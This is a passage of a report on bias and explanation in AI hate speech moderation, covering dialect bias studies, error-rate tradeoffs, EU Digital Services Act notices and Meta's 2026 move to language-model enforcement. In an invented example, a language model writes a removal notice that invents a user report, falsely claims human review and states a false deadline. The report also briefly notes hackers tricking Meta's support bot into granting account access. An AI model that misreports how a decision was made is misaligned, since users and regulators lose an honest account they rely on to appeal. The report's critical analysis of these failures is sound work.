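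*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models and found that nine or all ten, depending on the scenario, had more negative associations with speakers of African American English. The bias may also enter through training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and found that their accuracy in matching human preferences was about 4% lower on average for texts in African American English.

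None of these three studies asked models to moderate posts, so they show only that the conditions for biased moderation still exist. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) came closer to testing moderation itself. It collected judgements from eight language model systems, and from Perspective, on 300 posts containing a slur for Black people, gay men or women. At least five members of the group targeted by the slur had judged whether each post used it in a reclaimed or a derogatory way.

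The systems agreed poorly with these annotators. Their Cohen's kappa scores, where 0 is the level of chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. For the slur against Black people, almost every score was negative. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation were more accurate than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

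However, the test was harder for the models than for the annotators, because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group and the basic prompt left this out. Readers often can't tell a reclaimed slur from an attack unless they know who wrote it, and a platform may not know this either. Most of the systems were also old, and one of the worst performers, WildGuard, was built to check requests to chatbots.

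Wang and Song tested newer models on HateCheck and found that most of the differences in false positive rates between groups disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group. GLM-5.3-Flash had seemed to flag too many harmless statements about Black people, but eight of its 13 errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set includes for only some groups. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen its sentences in training. Still, current models seem to rely less on group names than the 2024 services did.

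In sentences that differed only in the group targeted, Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than those about the other six groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic didn't significantly reduce either gap. Hy4 missed more attacks on immigrants when given the definition, which does not mention immigration status. Women had been among the best-served groups in the commercial audit, so a platform that changes its classifier may move the worst errors from one group to another.

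Users can see similar differences when they move between platforms. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran the same content through seven systems and found that their decisions differed systematically across 125 groups. Some systems treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group.

### Equal error rates, and why they can conflict

A classifier is fair in the sense that Hartmann and colleagues use, called equality of odds, if both of its error rates are the same for every group:

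false positive rate for A = false positive rate for B

recall for A = recall for B

The first condition protects people from wrongful removals, and the second gives them equal protection from hate speech. A platform has to check both. Sabadin and colleagues point out that if researchers report only false positives, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. For example, a classifier that never flags anything in Tagalog has a false positive rate of zero in that language, but it gives Tagalog speakers no protection from hate speech.

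Fixing one rate can spoil the other. Suppose a classifier gives slightly higher scores to group B's harmless posts because of their dialect:

| | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 0.80 | 1% | 80% |
| Group B, threshold 0.80 | 2% | 80% |
| Group B, threshold 0.87 | 1% | 65% |

Raising the threshold for group B gives both groups the same false positive rate, but it also lets through more of the hate speech in B's posts, much of which may be aimed at other members of the group. No threshold for B satisfies both conditions in this example. The platform would need a classifier that better separates B's harmless posts from its hateful ones, or it would have to make worse decisions about A.

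Chance and Chang found something similar in a real system, Google's ShieldGemma, which estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy. When they added a sentence permitting reclaimed language to the policy, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, which the system had been flagging too often, and by 0.06 for derogatory uses. The change made wrong flags rarer but risked missing real abuse.

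### When an explanation leads to an appeal

An explanation can lower a group's false positive rate if it helps people whose posts were wrongly flagged see that they have grounds to appeal. Whether this makes the system fairer depends on who appeals.

In an invented example, groups A and B each publish 100,000 harmless posts. The classifier wrongly flags 1,000 of A's and 2,000 of B's, so B's false positive rate is twice as high. The platform then starts sending explanations, and 80% of the appeals that follow succeed.

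| | Group A, 20% appeal | Group B, 10% appeal | Group B, 40% appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Posts restored | 160 | 160 | 640 |
| Errors that remain | 840 | 1,840 | 1,360 |
| Errors compared with A | – | 2.19 times | 1.62 times |

If *w* is the number of wrong flags, *a* the share of people who appeal and *s* the share of appeals that succeed, then:

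errors that remain = *w*(1 − *as*)

When only 10% of group B appeal, both groups have fewer errors than before, but the ratio between their error counts rises from 2.0 to 2.19. The difference stays at 1,000 posts, so a platform could truthfully report either that the gap had grown or that it hadn't changed. When 40% of B appeal, the ratio falls to 1.62. To close the gap, 72.5% of B would have to appeal.

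The outcome also depends on who decides the appeals. If 40% of group B appeal but reviewers accept only half of their appeals, 1,600 errors remain and the ratio is 1.90. That could easily happen if the reviewers misread the dialect in the same way as the original annotators. The first scenario, with fewer appeals from B, is also quite plausible, because people whose posts a platform has often removed by mistake may doubt that appealing is worth the effort.

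An explanation therefore affects fairness only if people act on it. Appeals by authors also can't help with missed hate speech, because the platform sends no notice about a post that the classifier never flagged. A platform could do more by using successful appeals to retrain the classifier, but if group B seldom appeals, the new training data will contain too few of its cases.

### Are the explanations equally good for every group?

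Nobody seems to have tested whether explanations narrow the gap in error rates between groups. In the closest studies, researchers compared the quality of explanations across groups. Talukdar and colleagues found that, with classifiers trained on HateXplain, highlighted words matched people's choices less well for posts about refugees than for posts about women.

Wang and Song found that when DeepSeek, GLM or Hy4 missed a hateful statement about women, the free-text reason denied an attack on a group, or described a personal matter, in 56% to 73% of cases. When the models correctly flagged the same statements about other groups, their reasons did this in at most 7% of cases. A woman who reported a missed post could therefore be told that it was a personal matter.

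Some of those reasons are more defensible than the comparison suggests. DeepSeek did not classify "I really am just going to murder that woman" as hate speech, on the grounds that it threatens one person rather than a group. It flagged the same sentence about all six other groups. But "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to the group. The same defence doesn't work for Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", because that sentence can hardly be about one person.

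Chance and Chang compared the vocabulary of the reasons. For reclaimed uses of the slur against gay men, the reasons often mentioned LGBTQ people unprompted. For the slur against Black people, they used vague terms such as "communities" and "empowerment" and rarely named the community until the prompt mentioned group membership. When definitions were added to the prompt, the reasons repeated their wording whichever label the model chose, and the explanations for all three slurs became more alike. A Black user could therefore get a more generic reason than a gay user for the same kind of mistake. Counting words is only a rough measure of quality, though, and nobody asked people from these groups to rate the explanations.

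There is even less evidence on how explanations affect readers from different groups. The clearest sign of a difference comes from a study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which edited tweets seemed to affect Asian and non-Asian participants unequally. There is no comparable study of people who write in African American English.

Research on hate speech detection often omits even basic measurements of bias. According to a summary in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026), Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 and found that only 20 (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. A platform that chooses a classifier from the published research will often have to measure the error rates for each group itself, because without them it can't tell whether its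 explanations have changed those rates.

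## The EU Digital Services Act: when giving reasons is compulsory

Reddit's moderators can choose whether to explain a removal, but since 2024 the Digital Services Act (DSA) has required platforms in the European Union to give reasons to users whose content they restrict. Most platforms must also hear complaints and send a copy of each statement of reasons to a public database. Researchers including Piot and Parapar cite this law as a motive for building models that explain their labels.

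### What the platform must tell the user

The duty to give reasons is in Article 17 of the text adopted by the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament. It applies when a platform removes or demotes a post, stops payments for it, or suspends an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's own terms. Bulk commercial spam is exempt. The statement of reasons must include:

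- what the platform did and, where relevant, in which countries and for how long
- the facts it relied on, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post or the platform found it
- any use of automated means to find the post or make the decision
- the law or the platform rule that the post breaks, and why it breaks it
- how to challenge the decision, through the platform, an outside body or a court

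The information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and good enough for the user to make effective use of those challenges.

The second and fourth items differ in much the same way as faithful and plausible explanations. The second requires the facts the platform relied on, so a convincing invention does not meet it. The fourth requires the reason a post breaks a rule, which an explainer can write even if that reason played no part in the decision. It is less clear whether "facts" include the words that raised a classifier's score. The article's own examples concern user reports and who made them, which suggests a record of events more than an account of how a model works.

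People who report a post have a weaker right. Under Article 16, the platform must tell them its decision and how to challenge it, but it doesn't have to give reasons at that stage. Someone who reports illegal hate speech that a classifier missed may therefore learn that the post will stay up without learning why.

### Complaints, and the limit on automation

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. This right covers users whose posts were restricted and people whose reports the platform rejected. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, and must give reasons for its answer either way.

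A platform may let software make the first decision alone, as long as it discloses this. But suitably qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make these "solely on the basis of automated means".

"Supervision" could mean that an employee approves hundreds of answers an hour drafted by a language model, which is much less than a fresh review. The experiments with GPT-3's arguments and with wrong legal suggestions suggest that people shift towards an answer when a model gives arguments for it, so an employee who reads the model's draft first is a weaker check than one who reads the post first.

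A user who loses can go to court, or to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins. Very small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints, dispute bodies and the database, but they must still give reasons.

### One removal, two notices

Suppose someone posts, "My neighbour calls Roma people vermin. Don't be like him." A classifier wrongly labels the quotation as the author's own view, and software removes the post, though nobody reported it and no moderator saw it.

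A template notice might read: "We removed your post because it breaks our rules on hate speech. If you disagree, you can ask for a review."

If a language model receives only the post, the rule and the label but has to write a complete statement, it might write: "We removed your post because it calls Roma people vermin. Our hateful conduct rule forbids comparing people to vermin because of their ethnicity. Another user reported the post, and our team reviewed it. You can ask for a review within 14 days."

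| Required information | Template | Language model | Does the pipeline have to record it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action taken | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facts relied on | Missing | Cites the words, but invents a user report | Yes, for how the platform found the post |
| Use of automation | Missing | False, claims a human review | Yes |
| Rule broken | Vague | Specific | Yes, if several rules could apply |
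| Why the post breaks it | Missing | Given, but wrong | No, the model can argue from the post and the rule |
| Ways to challenge | Incomplete | Incomplete, with a false deadline | Yes |

The second notice contains three false statements, although it looks far more complete. The invented deadline could do harm, because an author who reads the notice on day 15 may not realise that more than five months remain.

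The language model's notice does have one important advantage. Unlike the template, it shows the author that the platform attributed the neighbour's words to her, which she can point out in a complaint.

A platform could use ordinary software to take the action, the source of the flag, the use of automation and the ways to appeal from a log, and have the language model write only the sentence that connects the post to the rule. The log should also keep the version of the rule and of the classifier, since both may have changed by the time someone complains. The removal could still be wrong, but a false account of the process would no longer hide the mistake.

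### 630 million statements

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes the statement of reasons as the most developed of the existing records that cover individual decisions and have required contents. Article 24 requires platforms to send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that before the database opened in September 2023, outsiders mostly had totals covering six months or more.

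The newest figures come from *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), which covers all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted for the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The count for the first 100 days in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) works out to a similar rate, 3.5 million a day. The statements cover every kind of violation, not just hate speech.

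Platforms also publish their own transparency reports, which should describe the same decisions. The last two columns compare the restrictions each platform imposed on its own initiative for breaches of its terms.

| Platform | All statements (millions) | Own-initiative, in database (millions) | Own-initiative, in platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184.06 | 183.87 | 171.81 |
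| TikTok | 169.25 | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Pinterest | 169.07 | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Instagram | 53.17 | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| YouTube | 51.88 | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 2.45 | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| X | 0.22 | none | 20.87 |
| LinkedIn | 0.18 | 0.15 | 4.01 |

(YouTube's last two figures leave out advertisements, which make up most of its statements and match its report closely.)

The database matches the transparency reports of Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest fairly closely, but X reported almost 21 million restrictions for which the database has no statements. X submits statements only about illegal content, and it labelled nearly all of those posts "synthetic media". The counts of actions that follow a user's report match no better. Snapchat has 1,755,538 such actions in the database and 2,961 in its transparency report. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which source is right, or whether platforms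 count differently.

### How many decisions are automated?

The database has separate fields for detection and decision. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), platforms state whether software found the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, and these alone make up about a quarter of all statements from the eight platforms. Pinterest classed 99% of its statements as partially automated decisions on content that no software had detected. X marked almost all of its decisions as not automated but apparently made nearly all of them on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram classed none of theirs as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation. Platforms seem to use the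 same three labels for different things, so an overall percentage would mean little.

This matters to users as well as researchers. If a platform gives two conflicting official descriptions of its automation, users have little reason to rely on the statement about automation in a removal notice.

The law also requires platforms to report accuracy figures for automated moderation, and very large platforms must break these down by official EU language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. A breakdown by language is the closest these figures come to the group comparisons needed to assess fairness, but it would not reveal dialect bias within a language.

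Most of the overall figures look excellent. X reported a precision of 99.8% and a recall of 98.7%. The Twitter audit found about 80% of hateful tweets still online after five months, but it covered an earlier period and only hate speech, so it doesn't directly contradict X's figures. Facebook reported a recall of only 52% and a precision of 96%, which would mean about 7.4 million of its 184 million restrictions in six months were mistakes. Outsiders can't check any of these rates from the database, because it doesn't contain the posts.

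### Why the stated grounds are so vague

Because the posts are missing, the stated ground is the main clue to what happened. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, report an estimate from *Automated Transparency* that over 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. They also cite Groesch and colleagues, who found that nearly half of the platforms they analysed gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

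Platforms must choose one of 17 categories. Hate speech fits best under "illegal or harmful speech", but a platform can also choose "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which applies to any post that breaks its rules. Platforms seldom use the more specific fields, which are optional.

Ranucci and colleagues argue that the form itself is part of the problem. They had GPT-4.1 sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the 17 categories, and the catch-all category received 21.4% of the assignments, more than any other. This is weak evidence, because one person checked a sample and agreed with only about 30% of the model's assignments to the specific categories. The overlap in the official form is more convincing. The catch-all category has its own entries for nudity and age restrictions, although other categories cover much of the same content, so a company worried about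 choosing the wrong category has an obvious safe option.

The database is still an imperfect guide to what users read. Platforms must remove personal data before submitting a statement, so the notice a user receives could be more specific than the public copy. Measuring that difference would require collecting notices from users.

### Language models that help people report posts

Article 16 also requires platforms to make it easy for people who report illegal content to explain why it is illegal. If a report makes the illegality clear without detailed legal examination, the platform is treated as knowing about it. The platform can then lose its protection from liability if it fails to act quickly.

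In their experiment on wrong legal advice, Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether a language model could help with this task, using a form modelled on Facebook's and cases based on German criminal law. People coped much better with wrong advice when the model showed points for and against several laws than when it suggested only one.

How much seeing both sides helped depended on the type of error. Some wrong suggestions were near misses, such as citing the law on public incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on hate speech. Others were too broad or had nothing to do with the post. Near misses reduced accuracy most, and seeing both sides helped most against them. Irrelevant suggestions misled fewer people in the first place. This is worrying for explanations of flags, because a capable language model's mistakes will mostly be plausible.

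The experiment doesn't show whether platforms should add such an assistant. The main results don't include the accuracy of the unaided group, so either assistant could be better or worse than none. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the experiment can't measure any effect on false reports. According to the abstract, the single suggestion "can degrade" the reasons people give, but the results show no reliable difference between the three groups. A platform that wanted better-written reports would need a different kind of help, such as a prompt that points out what is missing.

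### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission enforces the Act against very large platforms, and national authorities handle most other enforcement. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes the stages of a Commission case. The Commission can open an investigation and then issue preliminary findings, which state its concerns but do not establish a breach. A final decision can establish a breach and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Before the final decision, a company can offer binding commitments, which Peers compares to a settlement.

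The main case on reports and appeals ended in a settlement of this kind. The European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's commitments on reporting and complaints legally binding for Facebook and Instagram, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to carry them out, so it is too early to know whether appeals will improve. The Commission has made no final finding that Meta's earlier system broke the law.

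X received a final decision and a €120 million fine in December 2025, but Sekwenz and colleagues cite the decision for the misleading "verified" checkmark, not for removal notices. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission approved the company's plan to correct its violations. No platform seems to have been fined yet for vague statements of reasons. Such a case would be hard to bring, because the Act requires reasons to be as specific as "reasonably possible" but sets no benchmark for this.

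### Accountability or paperwork

The best argument for making reasons compulsory is that platforms can't choose who gets one. Reddit's moderators may explain removals mainly to people they expect to listen. Article 17 also covers the users a moderator would rather ignore. It links the reason to a right of appeal, which can correct a mistake even if the reason is poor. The database has also allowed researchers to discover that millions of statements were missing, which they could not have done without it.

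Critics can reply that platforms have met the formal requirement hundreds of millions of times while telling the public very little. For the database, the evidence mostly supports this criticism. Outsiders can use it to check whether a company's different accounts of its moderation are consistent, but not whether any particular removal was right. The database also omits hateful posts that platforms left up, so it can't show whether platforms protect people unequally from hate speech.

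Language models could make this harder to see, because they can word each reason differently. Researchers can recognise a formula when it is repeated across a million statements. Varied reasons would look much more informative, even if each only defended a label that the model writing it could not change.

There is very little evidence on notices to individual users, which is the main reason it is less discouraging. Even a flawed reason can help if it shows the user what the platform misunderstood, as in the Roma example.

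A small audit could show how reliable these notices are, which collecting more statements would not. The Act already requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits. If auditors could compare the posts, notices and logs for a random sample of 1,000 hate speech removals from one platform, they could estimate the share of wrong removals to within about three percentage points. They could also count how many notices gave a false account of the decision.

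## Meta in 2026: language models that enforce the rules and explain removals

Facebook and Instagram would be good places for such an audit, because Meta is handing much of its human reviewers' work to language models. It has also released an assistant that can tell users why their posts were taken down. These changes came after Meta relaxed its hate speech rule and cut back automated enforcement.

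### Looser rules and fewer removals

In January 2025, Meta began to allow some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people that it had previously restricted, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. It also decided to focus its automated systems on "illegal and high-severity violations", such as terrorism, drugs and fraud, and to rely more on user reports for less serious violations. Fortune (2025) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, was more worried about this change in enforcement than about the end of Meta's fact-checking programme, which got most of the attention.

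Meta changed its classifiers, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. The company had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. It reported that the number of mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025.

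Part of that improvement may come from removing fewer posts. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Facebook removed significantly fewer posts for hateful content. A system that removes half as many posts makes half as many wrong removals, even if it is no more accurate.

It is harder to tell whether users now see more hate speech. Meta reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed about the same. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. Both could be true, because Meta's figure leaves out comments that its current rule allows, even if their targets find them hateful.

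### From clearing queues to making decisions

Meta's first-quarter report also describes an early use of language models, which was to take posts out of the human review queue when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. Clearing posts in this way is close to the opposite of an explainer's task, which is to justify every flag. Meta was also testing language models to judge violations, and said they were starting to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it didn't name.

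The larger change came on 19 March 2026, when Meta announced the support assistant in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) and said that "more advanced AI systems" would take over more enforcement in the next few years. Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that these systems use large language models and will do some of the work of outside moderation companies.

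The transition seems to have gone faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta wanted to raise this to more than 90% by the end of 2026, though The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the target applies only to some types of content. It's not known whether hate speech is one of them. The Financial Times's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its motive was quality.

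Meta had been using Google's Gemini for this work but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Appeal decisions are probably better training data than first decisions, because someone has looked at the post again. But reviewers applied a stricter hate speech rule before January 2025, so a model trained on any decisions from that time could learn to remove posts that Meta now allows.

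### Which decisions people still make

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of the design, though it and the other reports only partly show who does what. Meta compares a new system with the company's most experienced reviewers before the system makes real decisions. Meta says it will move to "AI-first enforcement" only when the system has consistently outperformed existing methods in all its tests.

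| | Known role | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Search for violations, with higher thresholds since 2025 | Whether they choose the posts that language models read |
| Language models | Clear harmless posts from queues and decide many reviews | Their share of hate speech decisions, and what happens when they are unsure |
| People | Write policies, train and test models, decide appeals against disabled accounts | Whether a person decides an appeal about a single post |

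The last gap matters most to someone whose post Meta has wrongly removed as hate speech. Meta says users can still appeal, but it promises a human decision only for appeals about disabled accounts. EU law requires staff to supervise decisions on appeals, but elsewhere the same kind of model could decide both the removal and the appeal.

The Oversight Board's case about a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor shows how much routing can matter. Two people, including the councillor, reported the video for bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review. Both appealed, and again no person looked at it. By the time the Board decided the case, the video and its album had received more than 5,000 views.

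A language model with enough capacity to read every report might have helped here by checking the video against the hate speech rule as well as the bullying rule that the two people had chosen. But a human review might not have changed the outcome, since Meta still found no violation when the Board raised the case. The user posted the video in November 2025, so the case is not evidence of how the systems announced in March perform.

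### Where the assistant's reasons come from

According to Meta, the assistant makes it "easier to see why your content was taken down". It can show users their appeal options and let them track what happens next. Meta has not disclosed whether the assistant repeats a recorded reason or writes a new one.

If the assistant looks up the rule that Meta recorded when it removed the post, its answer will be as accurate as the record, although it may not add much to the original notice. If the model that made the decision also saved its reasons, the assistant could repeat those. But if the assistant receives only the post and the name of the rule, it has to work out a justification when the user asks, which would make it the explainer in a classify-then-explain pipeline.

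Users could partly test this by asking about the same removal in several separate chats. If the assistant cites a slur in one chat and a comparison with animals in another, it can't just be repeating a record. Consistent answers would prove less, because a language model can produce the same wrong justification every time. A proper test would compare the answers with Meta's log of each decision, which outsiders can't see.

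Meta has published little about how good the assistant's answers are. It says the assistant usually responds in under five seconds and that most people who gave feedback reported a positive experience. That feedback was voluntary and covers everything the assistant does, including password resets.

The support system has had at least one serious failure: in May 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports about 20,000 accounts, while Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports 34,000. This is a different failure from giving a wrong reason, but it strengthens the case for outside testing.

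### Good results on scams

Meta supported its March announcement with results from early tests.

| Task | Reported result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day found and stopped | Review teams, which had caught none of these |
| Finding fake celebrity accounts | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Not stated, presumably the period before |
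| Finding adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much violating content and over 60% fewer mistakes | Review teams |
| Finding harmful advertisements | 7% fewer views of ads with scams and other serious violations | Not stated, presumably the period before |

These results are impressive if they hold up, but none concerns hate speech. Scams often involve facts that a system can check. In one of Meta's examples, the model detected a real shop's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Identifying hate speech may require judging whether the writer is quoting someone, or whether "refugees" means all refugees. Twitter was also much better at removing scams and adult content than hate speech, so success with those categories is weak evidence about hate speech.

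Meta also says that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. That figure describes coverage, and a system can cover a language but still make many mistakes in it.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

In a November 2026 statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta said its latest tests showed that on average the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. Meta had already given the same two figures in June and July, so either performance hadn't changed or the company was repeating an earlier result. The November statement didn't name the model, so the figures could describe Gemini, Muse Spark or both.

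Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. If the new systems find 10% more violations, they remove 990 posts correctly. If the 13% reduction applies to the number of wrong removals, that number falls from 100 to 87. If it applies to the share of removals that are wrong, the share falls from 10% to 8.7%, which means about 94 wrong removals, because the systems remove more posts in total. Either way, precision improves modestly, from 90% to between 91% and 92%.

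An average can also hide a decline in one area. In this invented example, the new systems make half as many mistakes again on hate speech:

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the new systems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Everything else | 90 | 72 | −20% |
| Total | 100 | 87 | −13% |

The same could happen with languages if the models do well in English, which probably makes up a large part of any test, but badly in a smaller language.

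Meta also regularly reports the precision of all its removals, meaning the share that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were wrong therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8%, a larger improvement than the test result suggests.

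Language models may have contributed to the improvement, but Meta had also been raising thresholds and turning off poor classifiers. The figures combine all kinds of violation, so precision for hate speech could be much lower. They also don't count the violations that Meta missed. The only change in the report that Meta attributes to language models is a fall in adult nudity on Facebook.

### What employees and banned users report

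Meta's statement was a reply to employees who had told the Guardian about "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half their staff. They said the AI systems struggle with nuance and remove posts they shouldn't. The problems were worse in languages other than English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). One employee said it had become much harder to reach someone who could fix a mistake, even for people who know somebody at the company. In June, insiders had already complained that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance, which the company denied.

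These accounts come from a few anonymous people, so they can't show how often the systems are wrong. Employees may also hear mostly about the cases that went badly. But the accounts and Meta's figures could both be correct, since the new systems could make fewer mistakes on average and still do badly in some languages. If fewer people are available to correct mistakes, each mistake may also last longer and do more harm.

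One outside count is consistent with what the employees described. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The number could also have grown because more people learned where to report takedowns, and the count doesn't show how many takedowns were wrong or which system made them.

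Camille Hanson ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion and said they had broken its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, but a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals.

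Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts that the New York Times asked about. If so, these bans are evidence against the old systems, not the new ones. Constantin also writes that Meta had said AI would handle appeals, which conflicts with Meta's statement that people make the final decision when an account is disabled. Someone whose appeal is refused can't tell whether AI or a person made the final decision.

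The only reason Hanson got was the name of a rule, which gave her nothing specific to dispute. Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost a Juneteenth celebration group's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. A notice that identified the posts and when they appeared might have helped her prove the hacking. Neither case concerns hate speech, but users whose posts are removed under the hate speech rule need the same kind of detail.

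### The Oversight Board's review

The Oversight Board has been cautiously positive about the change. It expects language models to explain decisions better, reduce wrongful removals, find more violations, improve moderation in languages with little training data and spare human reviewers some disturbing material. In their March response, Aswad and colleagues also listed risks. Language models can be biased or invent facts, they still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and they may adapt too slowly in a crisis. The co-chairs asked for regular audits of the systems' actual performance.

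On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board invited public evidence for a report on how companies should use language models in moderation. It asked how these models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how to prevent models from making things up, and what companies should tell users about decisions and appeals. The Board will also draw on "early, confidential access" to Meta's new system.

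That access could make the report much better informed than anything outsiders can write. But if the details stay confidential, readers will have to rely on the Board's judgement without being able to check it. The report doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The Board did publish a report on language models in July, but it was about whether the models themselves restrict speech, according to *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026).

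Coded hate speech can be hard to detect. In a reply to the Board, CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, described an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. Its text was "6 million" with a minus sign before it and a juice box emoji after it. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so the video celebrates the Holocaust without using a hateful word. Meta says its new systems can interpret emoji meanings and code words, and posts like this would be a good test of that claim.

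### The data an outsider would need

For hateful conduct, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common violations are, how many posts Meta acted on, and how many of these it found before anyone reported them. It also covers how many posts users appealed and how many Meta restored. It doesn't break these figures down by language, by targeted group or by whether a person or a model made the decision.

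The estimate of how common violations are may also become harder to interpret. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help to produce it. If similar models remove posts and measure what is left, the estimate will leave out any hate speech that both miss. Changing who labels the posts can also affect the estimate. In late 2025, Meta's estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and the company attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained human reviewers and organised their work.

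To judge Meta's claims about hate speech, an outsider would need:

- precision and recall for hate speech alone, with correct answers set by people who haven't seen the model's decision
- the same figures for each language and each targeted group
- separate results for classifiers, language models and human reviewers, with the number of decisions each made
- the tests behind the 13% and 10% figures, including the model, the languages, the kinds of violation and who the human reviewers were
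- the number of appeals that a person decided, and how many of them succeeded
- a sample of removed posts with the recorded reason, the notice and the assistant's answer

If 10% of human removals and 8.7% of the models' removals are wrong, a study would need to check about 7,900 removals of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An audit of 1,000 removals would be too small for that, but it would be enough to reveal a large problem in one language.

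Testing the assistant would take fewer posts. Auditors could collect hate speech removals that independent reviewers had judged to be wrong, ask the assistant about each one, and count how often it defended the removal.
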